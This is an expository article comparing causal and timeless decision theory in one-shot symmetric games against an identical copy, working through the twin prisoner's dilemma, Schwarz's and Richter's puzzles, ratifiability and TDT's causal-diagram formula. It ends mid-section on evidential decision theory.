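# Causal and timeless decision theory in one-shot games against an identical copy

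## What is a game against an identical copy, and how do the two theories choose?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control, which in game theory include the choices of other agents. In a one-shot game against an identical copy, an agent plays once against another agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same information. The two have no contact, and each wants only the best result for itself.

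Games against an identical copy have drawn attention because followers of two decision theories choose differently in the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theory (CDT), one of the standard theories in philosophy, ranks actions by what they cause, and its followers defect. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2009 and 2010, ranks the possible results of a computation that both players run, and its followers cooperate.

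### The set-up

"Alice" and "Bob" name the two seats in the game. A seat is a player's position and its payoffs. The same kind of agent sits in both, so the names don't imply different personalities.

Alice and Bob choose at the same moment from a list of actions that both know. They can't communicate beforehand and have no dealings afterwards. Selfish people in this position lack the usual reasons to treat each other well, because they can't make promises, carry out threats or earn reputations. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) describes the players in such a game as causally isolated. Alice and Bob may share a history, such as a common manufacturer or the same teachers, which may explain why they are alike, but nothing Alice does now affects Bob. Their actions can therefore be perfectly correlated although neither causes the other, and the two theories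 disagree about what an agent should make of that correlation.

An identical copy is a second agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. The procedure is the agent's whole method for choosing an action based on its beliefs and goals. The inputs are everything that method uses, including memories and the description of the game. Two runs of one program from the same starting state qualify, but human twins do not, because their memories differ. Identical copies take the same action unless their procedure uses a random device that can give them different results.

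Both players also know all of this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, which game theorists call common knowledge. An agent unsure whether it faced a copy would first have to estimate the probability that it did, and its best action might depend on that probability.

The last assumption is that each player cares only about their own payoff, and the puzzle depends on it. In the running example, from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), dollars stand for utility, a measure of how much an agent values an outcome. If Alice cared about Bob's welfare, the figures would already have to reflect it. Suppose each player valued the total that the two of them receive. Mutual cooperation would then be worth $2,000,000 to each, one cooperation and one defection $1,001,000, and mutual defection $2,000. Cooperating would be better for Alice whatever Bob did,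 so she would have reason to cooperate without any theory about copies.

### How to read a payoff table

The example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each player can cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
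| Alice cooperates | $1,000,000; $1,000,000 | $0; $1,001,000 |
| Alice defects | $1,001,000; $0 | $1,000; $1,000 |

The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and the same payoff table. Bob's payoffs are Alice's with the roles exchanged, so four letters are enough to describe the game. Action 1 is cooperation and action 2 is defection, and the payoffs are given from the point of view of either player.

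| Payoff | Player's own action | Opponent's action | Value in the twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| b | 1 | 2 | $0 |
| c | 2 | 1 | $1,001,000 |
| d | 2 | 2 | $1,000 |

Any symmetric game with two actions fits this scheme, with different values for the four payoffs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c > a > d > b, an ordering Altair writes with different letters. A player's best result is to defect against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and the worst is to cooperate against a defector.

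A dominant action is one that pays its player more than any other, whatever the opponent does. Defection is dominant here. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. The gain is $1,000 either way. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly weaker definition, on which a dominant action need only be sometimes better and never worse. In this game the two definitions agree.)

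A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy may be a single action or a plan to choose at random with set probabilities. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would lose $1,000. In any other pair of strategies, at least one player has some chance of cooperating and would do better by defecting for certain, because defection is dominant. For example, a player who switched to defection while the other kept cooperating would gain $1,000.

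To apply the definition, we imagine that one player changes their action and the other does not. But exact copies with no random device always reach a matching outcome, one in which both take the same action, so they receive either a or d. Followers of both theories can accept this prediction. Alice may be certain that Bob will do whatever she does and still wonder whether she should imagine his action changing along with hers when she considers an action she has not yet taken.

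### Two meanings of "asymmetric payoffs"

People use "asymmetric payoffs" to mean either that players receive different amounts when their actions differ, or that swapping the players' positions would change what each action offers them. The twin dilemma has asymmetric payoffs only in the first sense. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing, so b ≠ c in the notation. The game itself is still symmetric, because Alice and Bob could swap positions without changing what each action offers them.

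Alice and Bob can also have different payoffs. If mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma paid Bob $500 instead of $1,000,000, and every other payoff stayed the same, Alice would still much prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bob would prefer mutual defection, which pays him $1,000.

A game of this sort also makes it less clear what "identical" means. In a symmetric game, the two rooms can contain the same sheet of instructions. If the payoffs depend on the seat, and each player knows which seat it occupies, one sheet has to read "you are Alice" and the other "you are Bob". The decision procedure is still the same, but its inputs differ in one line, and it can return different answers to different inputs. Both meanings of asymmetry need examining, but games with one shared table come first because the copies in them are fully identical and it is clear what acting alike means.

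### The two rules

An agent following CDT chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

TDT is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision computation wherever that computation runs.

Two separate physical objects can carry out the same computation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's 2009 summary of the theory, gives the example of one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other shows before light could travel between the planets, because both calculators are doing the same arithmetic and it has only one answer. A follower of TDT thinks of her own deliberation in the same way. What she should do, given her beliefs and the payoffs,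 is a question with an answer, and a copy working on the same question elsewhere will get the same answer.

Although the two theories give opposite advice, followers of both try to maximise expected utility, and they compare actions by imagining that something were different while the rest of the world stayed as it is. They differ over what to vary. As a causal decision theorist, Alice imagines moving her own hand differently while Bob's stays where it is, but as a timeless decision theorist she imagines a different answer to the question they share, so both hands move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the same contrast, though between CDT and functional decision theory, using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "and" is one type of word, and each place it appears on this page is a token of it. A causal decision theorist varies the token, which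 is her particular act, whereas a timeless or functional decision theorist varies the type.

When nobody else is running or predicting the agent's computation, varying the agent's action has the same effects as varying the computation's output, so causal and timeless decision theory recommend the same choice. Most everyday choices are presumably close to this. An identical copy in the next room is about the simplest case in which the two recommendations can differ.

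TDT's rule includes the words "as if" because it does not require Alice to believe that her act causally influences Bob's, even slightly. A causal decision theorist and a timeless one can agree on every causal fact about the two rooms and still give different advice.

### Where the theories come from

The debate began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, it predicted that the agent would take only that box. CDT recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled, but agents who reason this way usually get only $1,000.

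According to Yudkowsky and Soares, David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin has the same decision-theoretic structure as Newcomb's problem. With the figures above, leaving the $1,000 corresponds to cooperating and a full opaque box corresponds to a cooperating twin, so the agent's four possible payoffs are a, b, c and d. One reason to study the game against a copy separately is that a copy has its own payoffs, which may differ from the agent's, while the predictor has no stake in the outcome.

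For decades the main alternative to CDT was evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. It recommends cooperating with a twin, because one's own cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too. The same reasoning seems to go wrong in other cases. In one example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory in its standard form advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Many theorists were dissatisfied with both theories.

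In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed another route to cooperation, which he called "superrationality". He argued that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same conclusion, so each should pick the action that is best if everyone picks it. Altair names this idea as the inspiration for TDT.

In 2009 Wei Dai, a participant in the online discussions where Yudkowsky had mentioned TDT, saw little hope that the theory would be published soon, so he posted an alternative. His post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, became the founding text of updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky followed with a summary of TDT that August, partly as a reply, and stated its rule as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". His longer *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents the theory as an extension of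 the causal networks that some causal decision theorists already used. He claimed that TDT takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, gives the causal answer in a puzzle of the same kind as the smoking lesion, and achieves mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. According to the LessWrong Wiki, TDT was motivated by the view that rationality should be about "winning", in the sense of agents achieving their ends, and not about behaving in ways that intuition labels rational.

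The first "successor" to timeless decision theory (TDT), proposed by Dai, was published before TDT itself. An agent following Dai's proposal considers what would happen if its program returned one output rather than another on a given input, and it does not explicitly update its probabilities on what it observes. Later versions use policy selection, in which the agent chooses a whole rule for mapping observations to actions. Functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most developed member of the family, and most of the recent debate is about it.

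### Which claims about functional decision theory also hold of TDT

Critics and defenders now mostly write about FDT rather than the older TDT. Judging by the formulas in the 2009 summary and the 2017 paper, an agent following either theory evaluates an action by supposing that her own decision computation returns it, and then works out what else would be different. If the copies share a payoff table, receive the same inputs and choose a single action, the two theories should recommend the same action. What Yudkowsky and Soares write about cooperation with a twin therefore applies to TDT as well.

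A deterministic computation has only one possible output on a given input, so supposing that it returned another is supposing something impossible, like a different product of 123 and 456. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. According to the 2009 summary, TDT had a similar problem, because it had no complete method for working out which things in the world depend on which computations. An identical copy is the easiest case in this respect, because the description of the game already states that the same computation runs in both rooms.

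Other claims about FDT do not carry over to TDT so easily. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among policies instead of single actions. They note that this matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, though not in the ones their paper treats. It may well matter in a game whose payoffs depend on the seat, since a policy can assign one action to "you are Alice" and another to "you are Bob". The two theories also handle observations differently. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent in Newcomb's problem should leave the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. That advice depends on her not reasoning in the ordinary way from what she sees, so a defender of TDT would need a separate argument for it.

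## What does causal decision theory recommend against a copy?

To apply causal decision theory, Alice needs one figure that the payoff table leaves out, namely how likely Bob is to play each action. Let p be her credence, or degree of belief, that he plays action 1. Her credence that he plays action 2 is then 1 − p, and her own actions have these expected payoffs:

- Action 1: pa + (1 − p)b
- Action 2: pc + (1 − p)d

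She chooses the action with the higher figure.

### Why p stays fixed

The same p appears in both lines because causal decision theory does not condition the probability of Bob's action on Alice's. An evidential decision theorist would use the probability of Bob's action given Alice's. Since Alice knows that Bob will do whatever she does, the first line would then be a and the second d.

Causal decision theorists refuse to do this, because Alice's action is evidence of Bob's but does not cause it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the principle that agents should choose actions that causally promote desirable outcomes, even when those actions are evidence of undesirable outcomes they do not cause.

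*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) compares the different formulas that the theory's founders used to express this idea. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) used counterfactuals, so Alice considers how likely it is that she would get a given payoff if she took a given action. David Lewis (1981) used "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies how the things Alice cares about do and do not depend causally on her present actions. She works out what an action would be worth under each hypothesis and weights each result by her credence in that hypothesis. Joyce's formula has the same form. Against a copy, only two hypotheses matter: that Bob plays action 1 whatever Alice does, and that he plays action 2 whatever she does. Her credence in the first is p, so Lewis's rule yields the two lines above. The counterfactual rule yields them too, because Bob's action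 would be the same whichever action Alice took.

Under causal decision theory, Alice should not ignore the outcomes in which she and Bob differ, even if she is sure that they will match. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argued this point using a game between two players who are not copies. The row player gets 3 or 0 from her first action and 10 or 2 from her second, depending on what her opponent does. She is certain that her opponent will make his best response to whatever she chooses, which means that she will get 3 from her first action or 2 from her second. If she ignores the other two outcomes, her first action looks better. Harper replied that she may ignore them only if the objective chance of her opponent's move depends on her own choice, and it does not, because the players move independently. That chance is therefore the same for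 both of her actions, and her second action gives her more whichever move he makes.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin dilemma, cooperating is worth $1,000,000p. Defecting is worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of p.

| Credence that Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates | Alice defects |
|---|---|---|
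| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1/2 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Alice can choose without having any idea what p is. Once she has decided to defect, she can infer that Bob will defect as well, so p falls to 0 and she expects only $1,000. But this gives her no reason to change her mind, since cooperating with a defector would pay her nothing. Two copies who follow CDT get $1,000 each and can foresee this from the start. (Copies who follow TDT compare a with d and cooperate.)

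A causal decision theorist can agree that her own cooperation would be good news. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner whose partner thinks much as she does. Her silence would be good news, but defenders of CDT deny that this gives her a reason to stay silent.

### Games without a dominant action

When neither action is dominant, Alice's choice depends on p, her credence that Bob plays action 1. Because she is certain that Bob will match her, p has to equal her credence that she will play action 1 herself. CDT requires her to hold p fixed while she compares her actions at a given moment, but p can change from one moment to the next as she leans towards one action or the other.

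Suppose first that the players do better by matching. In Hi-Lo, both players get 2 if they both play action 1, both get 1 if they both play action 2, and both get nothing if they differ. If Alice thinks Bob will play action 1 with probability p, action 1 is worth 2p to her and action 2 is worth 1 − p, so she prefers action 1 if p is above 1/3. If she starts at p = 1/2, she leans towards action 1, becomes more confident that Bob will play it, and so prefers it more strongly. If she starts at p = 1/4, the same thing happens with action 2, and she ends up certain that Bob will play action 2 and that action 1 would get her nothing.

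Each choice is best if the copy makes it too, so copies who follow CDT can end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. CDT doesn't rule out the starting point that leads to this outcome. According to *Initiating Coordination*, players who know the payoffs, and know that they both maximise utility, still have no grounds for assigning probabilities to each other's actions. The paper calls this the Hi-Lo paradox, but argues that ideal agents in ideal circumstances can reach the better outcome.

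### Schwarz's puzzle

The opposite happens when the players do better by making different choices. In *A puzzle for causal decision theory* (2008), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described the following game.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 0; 0 | 2; 2 |
| Alice plays 2 | 2; 2 | 1; 1 |

In the notation for symmetric games, a = 0, b = c = 2 and d = 1. Schwarz supposed that the two players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, that the universe is deterministic, and that the players know all this with certainty. Their actions will inevitably match, so each will get either 0 or 1. Action 2 therefore seems right. Schwarz found this more obvious than the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfectly reliable predictor, and he wanted to reach action 2 using CDT.

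If p is Alice's probability that Bob plays action 1, then action 1 is worth 2(1 − p) to her and action 2 is worth 1 + p. Suppose she decides on action 2. She is now certain that Bob will play it too, so p = 0, and she ought to switch because action 1 would give her 2 instead of 1. But if she decides on action 1, p becomes 1, and action 2 would give her 2 instead of 0. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it, so neither of Alice's actions is ratifiable. As a commenter pointed out to Schwarz, the game does have two Nash equilibria in which each player chooses a single action, but both require the players to act differently, which duplicates cannot do.

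All of this assumes that Bob would have acted the same if Alice had acted differently. Causal decision theorists think so because of how they usually evaluate such counterfactuals. If Alice actually plays action 2, and we ask what would have happened had she played action 1, we imagine a world that closely resembles ours up to her choice, departs from it just enough to let her play action 1, and then follows the ordinary laws. In a deterministic universe, her earlier state made action 2 inevitable, so the departure has to be a small miracle in her brain. It doesn't require a second miracle in Bob's brain, which would make the imagined world less like ours. So in the nearest world where Alice plays action 1, Bob still plays action 2, and they get 2 each.

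If Alice actually plays action 1, no miracle takes place and Bob plays action 1 as well. Schwarz wondered whether she could properly justify a move by the good result it would lead to while being certain that this result will never occur. He suggested that perhaps she should consider only worlds that she thinks might be actual. Action 1 would then be worth 0 and action 2 would be worth 1, which is the answer he wanted. But in the twin dilemma, the same restriction would make cooperating worth $1,000,000 and defecting worth $1,000, so anyone who adopted it in every case would have to give up CDT's best-known verdict.

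Determinism raises a further difficulty about what Alice can hold fixed. Elga imagines an agent who is more than 50% confident in certain deterministic laws. The agent considers the proposition that these laws, together with the state of the world at the start of 1900, guarantee that she will now raise her hand. She has no influence over the laws or over 1900. But most versions of CDT have her evaluate her options by supposing each in turn, and Elga proves that if she does this, her opinions about the laws and about 1900 cannot both stay the same throughout. Schwarz's argument varies the laws, which fail for an instant inside Alice's head. A theorist who instead kept the laws and altered the past would have to choose carefully which part to alter, since changing whatever made Alice and Bob alike could also change Bob's action.

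### Richter's button

A month later, Schwarz reported in *Ah, sh, push it!* that he had found the puzzle in a series of papers by the philosopher Reed Richter from the mid-1980s. In Richter's version, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If both push, each gets 10 euros. If exactly one pushes, each gets 100. If neither pushes, each loses 1,000.

Suppose, as Schwarz does, that the other person is a duplicate, and let p be the agent's credence that her duplicate will push. Pushing is worth 100 − 90p and not pushing is worth 1,100p − 1,000, so not pushing is better whenever p is above 110/119, or about 0.924. According to CDT, an agent who is confident that she and her duplicate will both push should therefore refrain, and if she acts on this advice they both lose 1,000 euros. The structure is the same as in Schwarz's table, but the stakes make the advice look much worse, and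 Schwarz thought it would be crazy not to push.

Harper reports that Richter took such cases to show the clear superiority of evidential decision theory. In the abstract of *Rationality, group choice and expected utility* (Richter 1985), Richter denied that one action is always more rational than another if the agent knows it would leave her better off. The principle Richter rejected unsettles a decision to push, because an agent certain that both will push knows she would be better off not pushing. Kelley (1988), in *Reflections on deliberative coherence*, agreed with Richter's solution to a version of the problem called "Button III", but denied that it was a counterexample to a standard general proposition of CDT.

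Richter later commented on Schwarz's post, describing a pair who make their living from this game and have both pushed 1,000 times in a row. He thought such a person could surely be confident that she and her clone were about to push again, and that if she went ahead, she would have given up CDT as her definition of rational choice. Schwarz accepted the inference but concluded that if we want to keep CDT, we have to deny that an agent can rationally be both confident about what she will do and fully reflective about it. He found this peculiar "but not actually so bad", since the surer she is that she will push, the surer she is that not pushing would pay more, which ought to weaken her inclination to push.

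Schwarz tested whether rationality alone could determine p by replacing the duplicate with a partner about whom the agent knows only that he is ideally rational. Suppose there were one reasonable credence for ideally rational people to have that another such person will push. If it were below 0.924 (Schwarz rounds to 0.925), all of them would push, so the credence should have been 1. If it were above 0.924, none of them would push, so it should have been 0. At exactly 0.924 they could do either, but nothing would justify expecting them to push with that particular probability. The difficulty is therefore not limited to exact copies, and Schwarz argued that evidential decision theorists face a version of it too.

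### Death in Damascus

Unstable choices of this kind have been discussed since the early days of CDT. Gibbard and Harper illustrated them in 1978 with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Death tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, having had an appointment there all along. In the decision problem, Death goes to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so he would do better to stay in Damascus, but if he expects to stay, he would do better to leave.

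The man is in much the same position as Alice in Schwarz's game, because he does well only if his choice differs from something that he cannot influence and that almost certainly matches it. But the two cities are equally deadly, so few people would insist that he ought to choose one over the other. The two matching outcomes are worth 0 and 1 in Alice's game and −1,000 and 10 in the button case, so in both of those cases one action does seem to be right.

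Armendt credits Richter's 1984 paper *Rationality revisited* with a lopsided version of the story. In Harper's telling, the man's mother lives in Damascus, and the chance to visit her makes staying slightly more attractive whether or not Death finds him. An evidential decision theorist would advise him to stay, but a causal decision theorist would still find both choices unstable, because deciding to stay remains strong evidence that Death is coming to Damascus.

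### Ratifiability and randomising

Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice, and Harper adapted it to CDT. To test an action, Alice supposes that she has chosen it and updates her credence about Bob. She then holds that credence fixed while she compares the action with the alternative. The action is ratifiable if the alternative is no better. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable action with the highest causal expected payoff.

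In the twin dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. In Hi-Lo, both actions are ratifiable, so Alice's choice still depends on her initial credence. In Schwarz's game, neither action is ratifiable. Harper accepted that CDT makes no recommendation when an agent has no ratifiable option, and called such cases pathological. He did not think Richter's game was one of them, because its players can randomise.

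Harper's solution carries over to Schwarz's game. Suppose Alice and Bob each independently play action 1 with probability 1/3. Both play action 1 with probability 1/9, both play action 2 with probability 4/9, and they differ with probability 4/9. Each can expect (1/9 × 0) + (4/9 × 1) + (4/9 × 2) = 4/3, which is more than the 1 they each get if both play action 2. The mixture is also ratifiable. If Bob plays action 1 with probability 1/3, both of Alice's actions are worth 4/3, so she gains nothing by switching to either. With any other shared probability, one of her actions would be better than the mixture. The corresponding solution to Richter's game is to push with probability 0.9244, which Harper calculates to be worth 16.8, compared with 10 if both push with certainty.

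### Deliberating until the actions are equally good

Brian Skyrms reached the same probabilities by modelling how an agent changes her mind. As Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Skyrms's agent becomes more confident that she will perform an action whenever it looks better than the alternative. In the simplest version, her confidence changes at a rate proportional to the difference in expected payoff. She then updates her beliefs about the world and recalculates the expected payoffs.

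In Schwarz's game, action 1 is worth 2(1 − p) and action 2 is worth 1 + p, a difference of 1 − 3p. If Alice starts at p = 1/2, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 1.5, so she leans towards action 2 and p falls. If she starts at p = 1/5, action 1 is worth 1.6 and action 2 is worth 1.2, so p rises. Her deliberation stops at p = 1/3, where both are worth 4/3. In Hi-Lo the difference is 3p − 1. The two actions are again equally good at p = 1/3, but if p is even slightly higher, she ends up certain to take action 1, and if it is even slightly lower, she ends up certain to take action 2.

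Philosophers disagree about whether Alice has to reach this balance before she acts. On Armendt's account of the debate, Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent must already have reached it when she decides. James Joyce argues that she should first use any free information that bears on her decision. Her current inclination is information of this kind, so if she loses nothing by deliberating, she should continue until she is indifferent. Armendt requires neither. He thinks CDT endorses whichever action is best given the agent's beliefs at the time, so Alice should play action 2 if she has to act when p is 1/2, and action 1 if she has to act when p is 1/5.

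### What should an indifferent agent do?

At p = 1/3, CDT ranks Alice's actions equally. Arntzenius would have her perform the mixed act, which he equates with acting while her beliefs are at p = 1/3. Joyce would have her break the tie by picking an action. Armendt accepts either method and offers the rule of thumb "just pick". Khan notes that only the plain actions are available in Skyrms's model, so an agent who stops at 1/3 is undecided.

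None of this helps the duplicates in Schwarz's puzzle very much. As another of Schwarz's commenters observed, if Alice tosses a coin in a deterministic universe, Bob's coin lands the same way, so randomising cannot make them differ. The figure of 4/3 depends on mismatches that Alice knows will never happen. If she is 1/3 confident that they will both play action 1 and 2/3 confident that they will both play action 2, she should expect a payoff of 2/3 rather than 4/3. She would get 1 by settling on action 2. The gap between calculated and actual expected payoffs is wider in the button case, where the balance point is calculated to yield 16.8 euros but duplicates at that point should expect to lose about 66.

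According to Armendt, Weirich described a similar obstacle in Death in Damascus. If the man used a random device, Death would know and would abandon the appointment book to come and find him. Armendt replies that such conditions restrict the man's options from outside, and that he can still break the tie by picking. In the button case, however, a duplicate who picks may pick not pushing, and she can then be certain of losing 1,000 euros.

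Schwarz tried to explain what is wrong with not pushing by pointing to the agent's beliefs. If not pushing maximises her expected payoff, she must be over 92% confident that her duplicate will push. That is a strange belief for someone who is considering not pushing and knows that her duplicate will do the same as her. This explanation seems right, but it does not apply to an agent who has reflected carefully and reached the balance point, where CDT is indifferent between pushing and not pushing. Schwarz admitted that there was "certainly something bad about this" and that he had no good answer.

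The problem gets worse if the players also have a safe option. Suppose Schwarz's game has a third action that pays 1.2 whatever the other player does, and that actions 1 and 2 each pay 2 against it. At p = 1/3, actions 1 and 2 are still worth 4/3, so CDT ranks the safe action below both of them. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have objected to CDT using unstable problems in which they think a safe option is the rational choice. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT recommends the risky choice only if the agent is neutral about risk. CDT's defenders can adopt a risk-averse version of the theory, or they can argue that risk aversion is irrational and dismiss the intuition in favour of playing it safe. For exact copies, though, risk is only part of the problem, because Alice can be certain that action 1 will leave her with 0 and action 2 with 1,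 both less than 1.2.

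## What does timeless decision theory recommend against a copy?

In the game with a safe option, a follower of timeless decision theory (TDT) who must pick a single action plays safe. She compares only the matching outcomes, which pay 0, 1 and 1.2, because she treats the two moves as one output of one computation. Her procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what causes what in the game.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that both players run.
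3. Draw an arrow from that node to each player's move.
4. Suppose that the node takes each possible value in turn, and work out what would follow.
5. Return the output with the highest expected payoff.

### Why the diagram needs an extra node

In a causal diagram, nodes stand for things we may be uncertain about, and arrows run from causes to effects. If two events don't affect each other and we already know all their causes, then learning how one turned out should give us no new information about the other.

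Yudkowsky found an exception, using another pair of calculators like those on Mars and Venus. One is in Mongolia and one is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both but haven't worked out the product. Someone trustworthy tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely. An ordinary causal diagram has arrows from the factory that made the calculators to the two machines, and from each machine to its display. Since you know the full state of both machines, the diagram implies that the displays are independent, which would give a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket paying $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for it, because you expect both calculators to show the same number.

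To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display, and calls its value the "Platonic output". He claims that our uncertainty about the product behaves like uncertainty about a common cause of the two displays, not that the number physically acts on the calculators.

He then has the agent represent her own decision in the same way, as the output of a computation. A computation, in his usage, is an algorithm applied to particular inputs. For example, multiplication is an algorithm, while multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation with one fixed output. Two agents who both follow TDT therefore share an algorithm, but they run the same computation only if their inputs also match. Identical copies in a symmetric game have the same algorithm and the same inputs, so they run the same computation.

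In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes the decision procedure only in words and illustrates it with Newcomb's problem. He postponed the formal version because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. The diagram for the prisoner's dilemma comes from Altair, who treats evidential, causal and timeless decision theory as the same calculation on different diagrams. All three diagrams start with a node for whatever made the players alike, such as studying decision theory at the same college.

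| Diagram | Arrows into Alice's move | Arrows into Bob's move | Node that Alice sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From the common causes | From the common causes | None |
| Causal decision theory | None | From the common causes | Her own move |
| Timeless decision theory, exact copy | From the shared computation | From the shared computation | The shared computation |

A causal decision theorist cuts the arrow into her own move, so nothing connects it to Bob's. A timeless decision theorist adds a node for the algorithm that both players run, cuts any arrows into that node, and keeps the arrows out of it. Altair's full diagram also has a node for other algorithms that the opponent may be running, which is unnecessary when the opponent is an exact copy but matters against other opponents. For example, a follower of TDT who knows that her opponent will cooperate whatever happens should defect.

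According to Altair, Wolfgang Spohn had also proposed adding nodes to such diagrams, though his represented the agent's intentions, and his 2003 version did not lead to mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma.

### The formula

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule as a formula. In slightly tidier notation, the agent returns

argmax<sub>A ∈ Actions</sub> Σ<sub>O ∈ Outcomes</sub> Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

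The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is a possible output, such as "cooperate", and Actions is the set of all of them.
- O is a way the whole game could turn out, and Outcomes is the set of all of those.
- Utility(O) is how much the agent values that outcome.
- The box-arrow, □→, stands for a counterfactual. "This computation yields A □→ O" means that if this computation returned A, the outcome would be O.
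- P( … | rest of universe) is the probability of that counterfactual, given what the agent knows about everything else.
- Σ adds up the results for all the outcomes, and argmax picks the A with the largest total.

The agent finds the probability using what causality researchers call surgery. She sets the node for her computation to A, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and follows the arrows from that node to see what changes. A causal decision theorist also performs surgery, but on her own physical act. The "rest of universe" includes the starting state of the agent's computation. Her upbringing, for example, helped determine which computation she runs, but once she knows the computation, she learns nothing more about its output from her upbringing.

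The words "this computation" refer to the calculation that the formula itself describes. Yudkowsky notes that a formal version would need a diagonal construction, the technique Kurt Gödel used to make statements of arithmetic refer to themselves. The agent evaluates the formula by supposing an output. If she had to run the computation to discover its output, she would have to finish deciding before she could evaluate the formula, and so would never finish.

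### The result in the twin prisoner's dilemma

Alice first supposes that the shared computation returns "cooperate", and then that it returns "defect".

| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Probability if the output is "cooperate" | Probability if the output is "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
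| Both defect | $1,000 | 0 | 1 |

An agent using timeless decision theory values "cooperate" at $1,000,000 and "defect" at $1,000, so she cooperates, as does Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who observes that her twin reasons as she does and asks how that reasoning should end. She would be better off if it ended in cooperation, so she decides that "this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*."

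Both players cooperate out of self-interest. Alice would defect if Bob would still cooperate, but no output of their shared computation gives her that outcome. A causal decision theorist who had decided to cooperate would change her mind, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. A follower of TDT has no such reason to reconsider, because when she supposes that she defects, she also supposes that Bob does.

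In any symmetric game with two actions and no randomising, a follower of TDT only needs to compare a with d, the payoffs when both players choose the same action. The mismatch payoffs b and c don't affect the choice. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from $1,001,000 to $100 million, a follower of TDT with no random device would still cooperate.

She also doesn't need a credence about Bob's move before she starts, so she can solve the games that trouble causal decision theorists without going back and forth. In Hi-Lo she compares 2 with 1 and plays action 1, whatever she initially expected Bob to do. In Schwarz's game she compares 0 with 1 and plays action 2. In Richter's button case she compares a gain of 10 euros with a loss of 1,000 and pushes.

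### How evidential decision theorists reach the same answer

An evidential decision theorist also cooperates with her twin. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a kind of diagram that can be used to show how her reasoning differs from a timeless decision theorist's. An ordinary causal diagram of the game has nodes for Alice's move, Bob's move and Alice's payoff. A mechanised graph also has a node for the mechanism that produces each of these. The mechanism behind each player's move is that player's decision rule, which determines what the player does in each situation.

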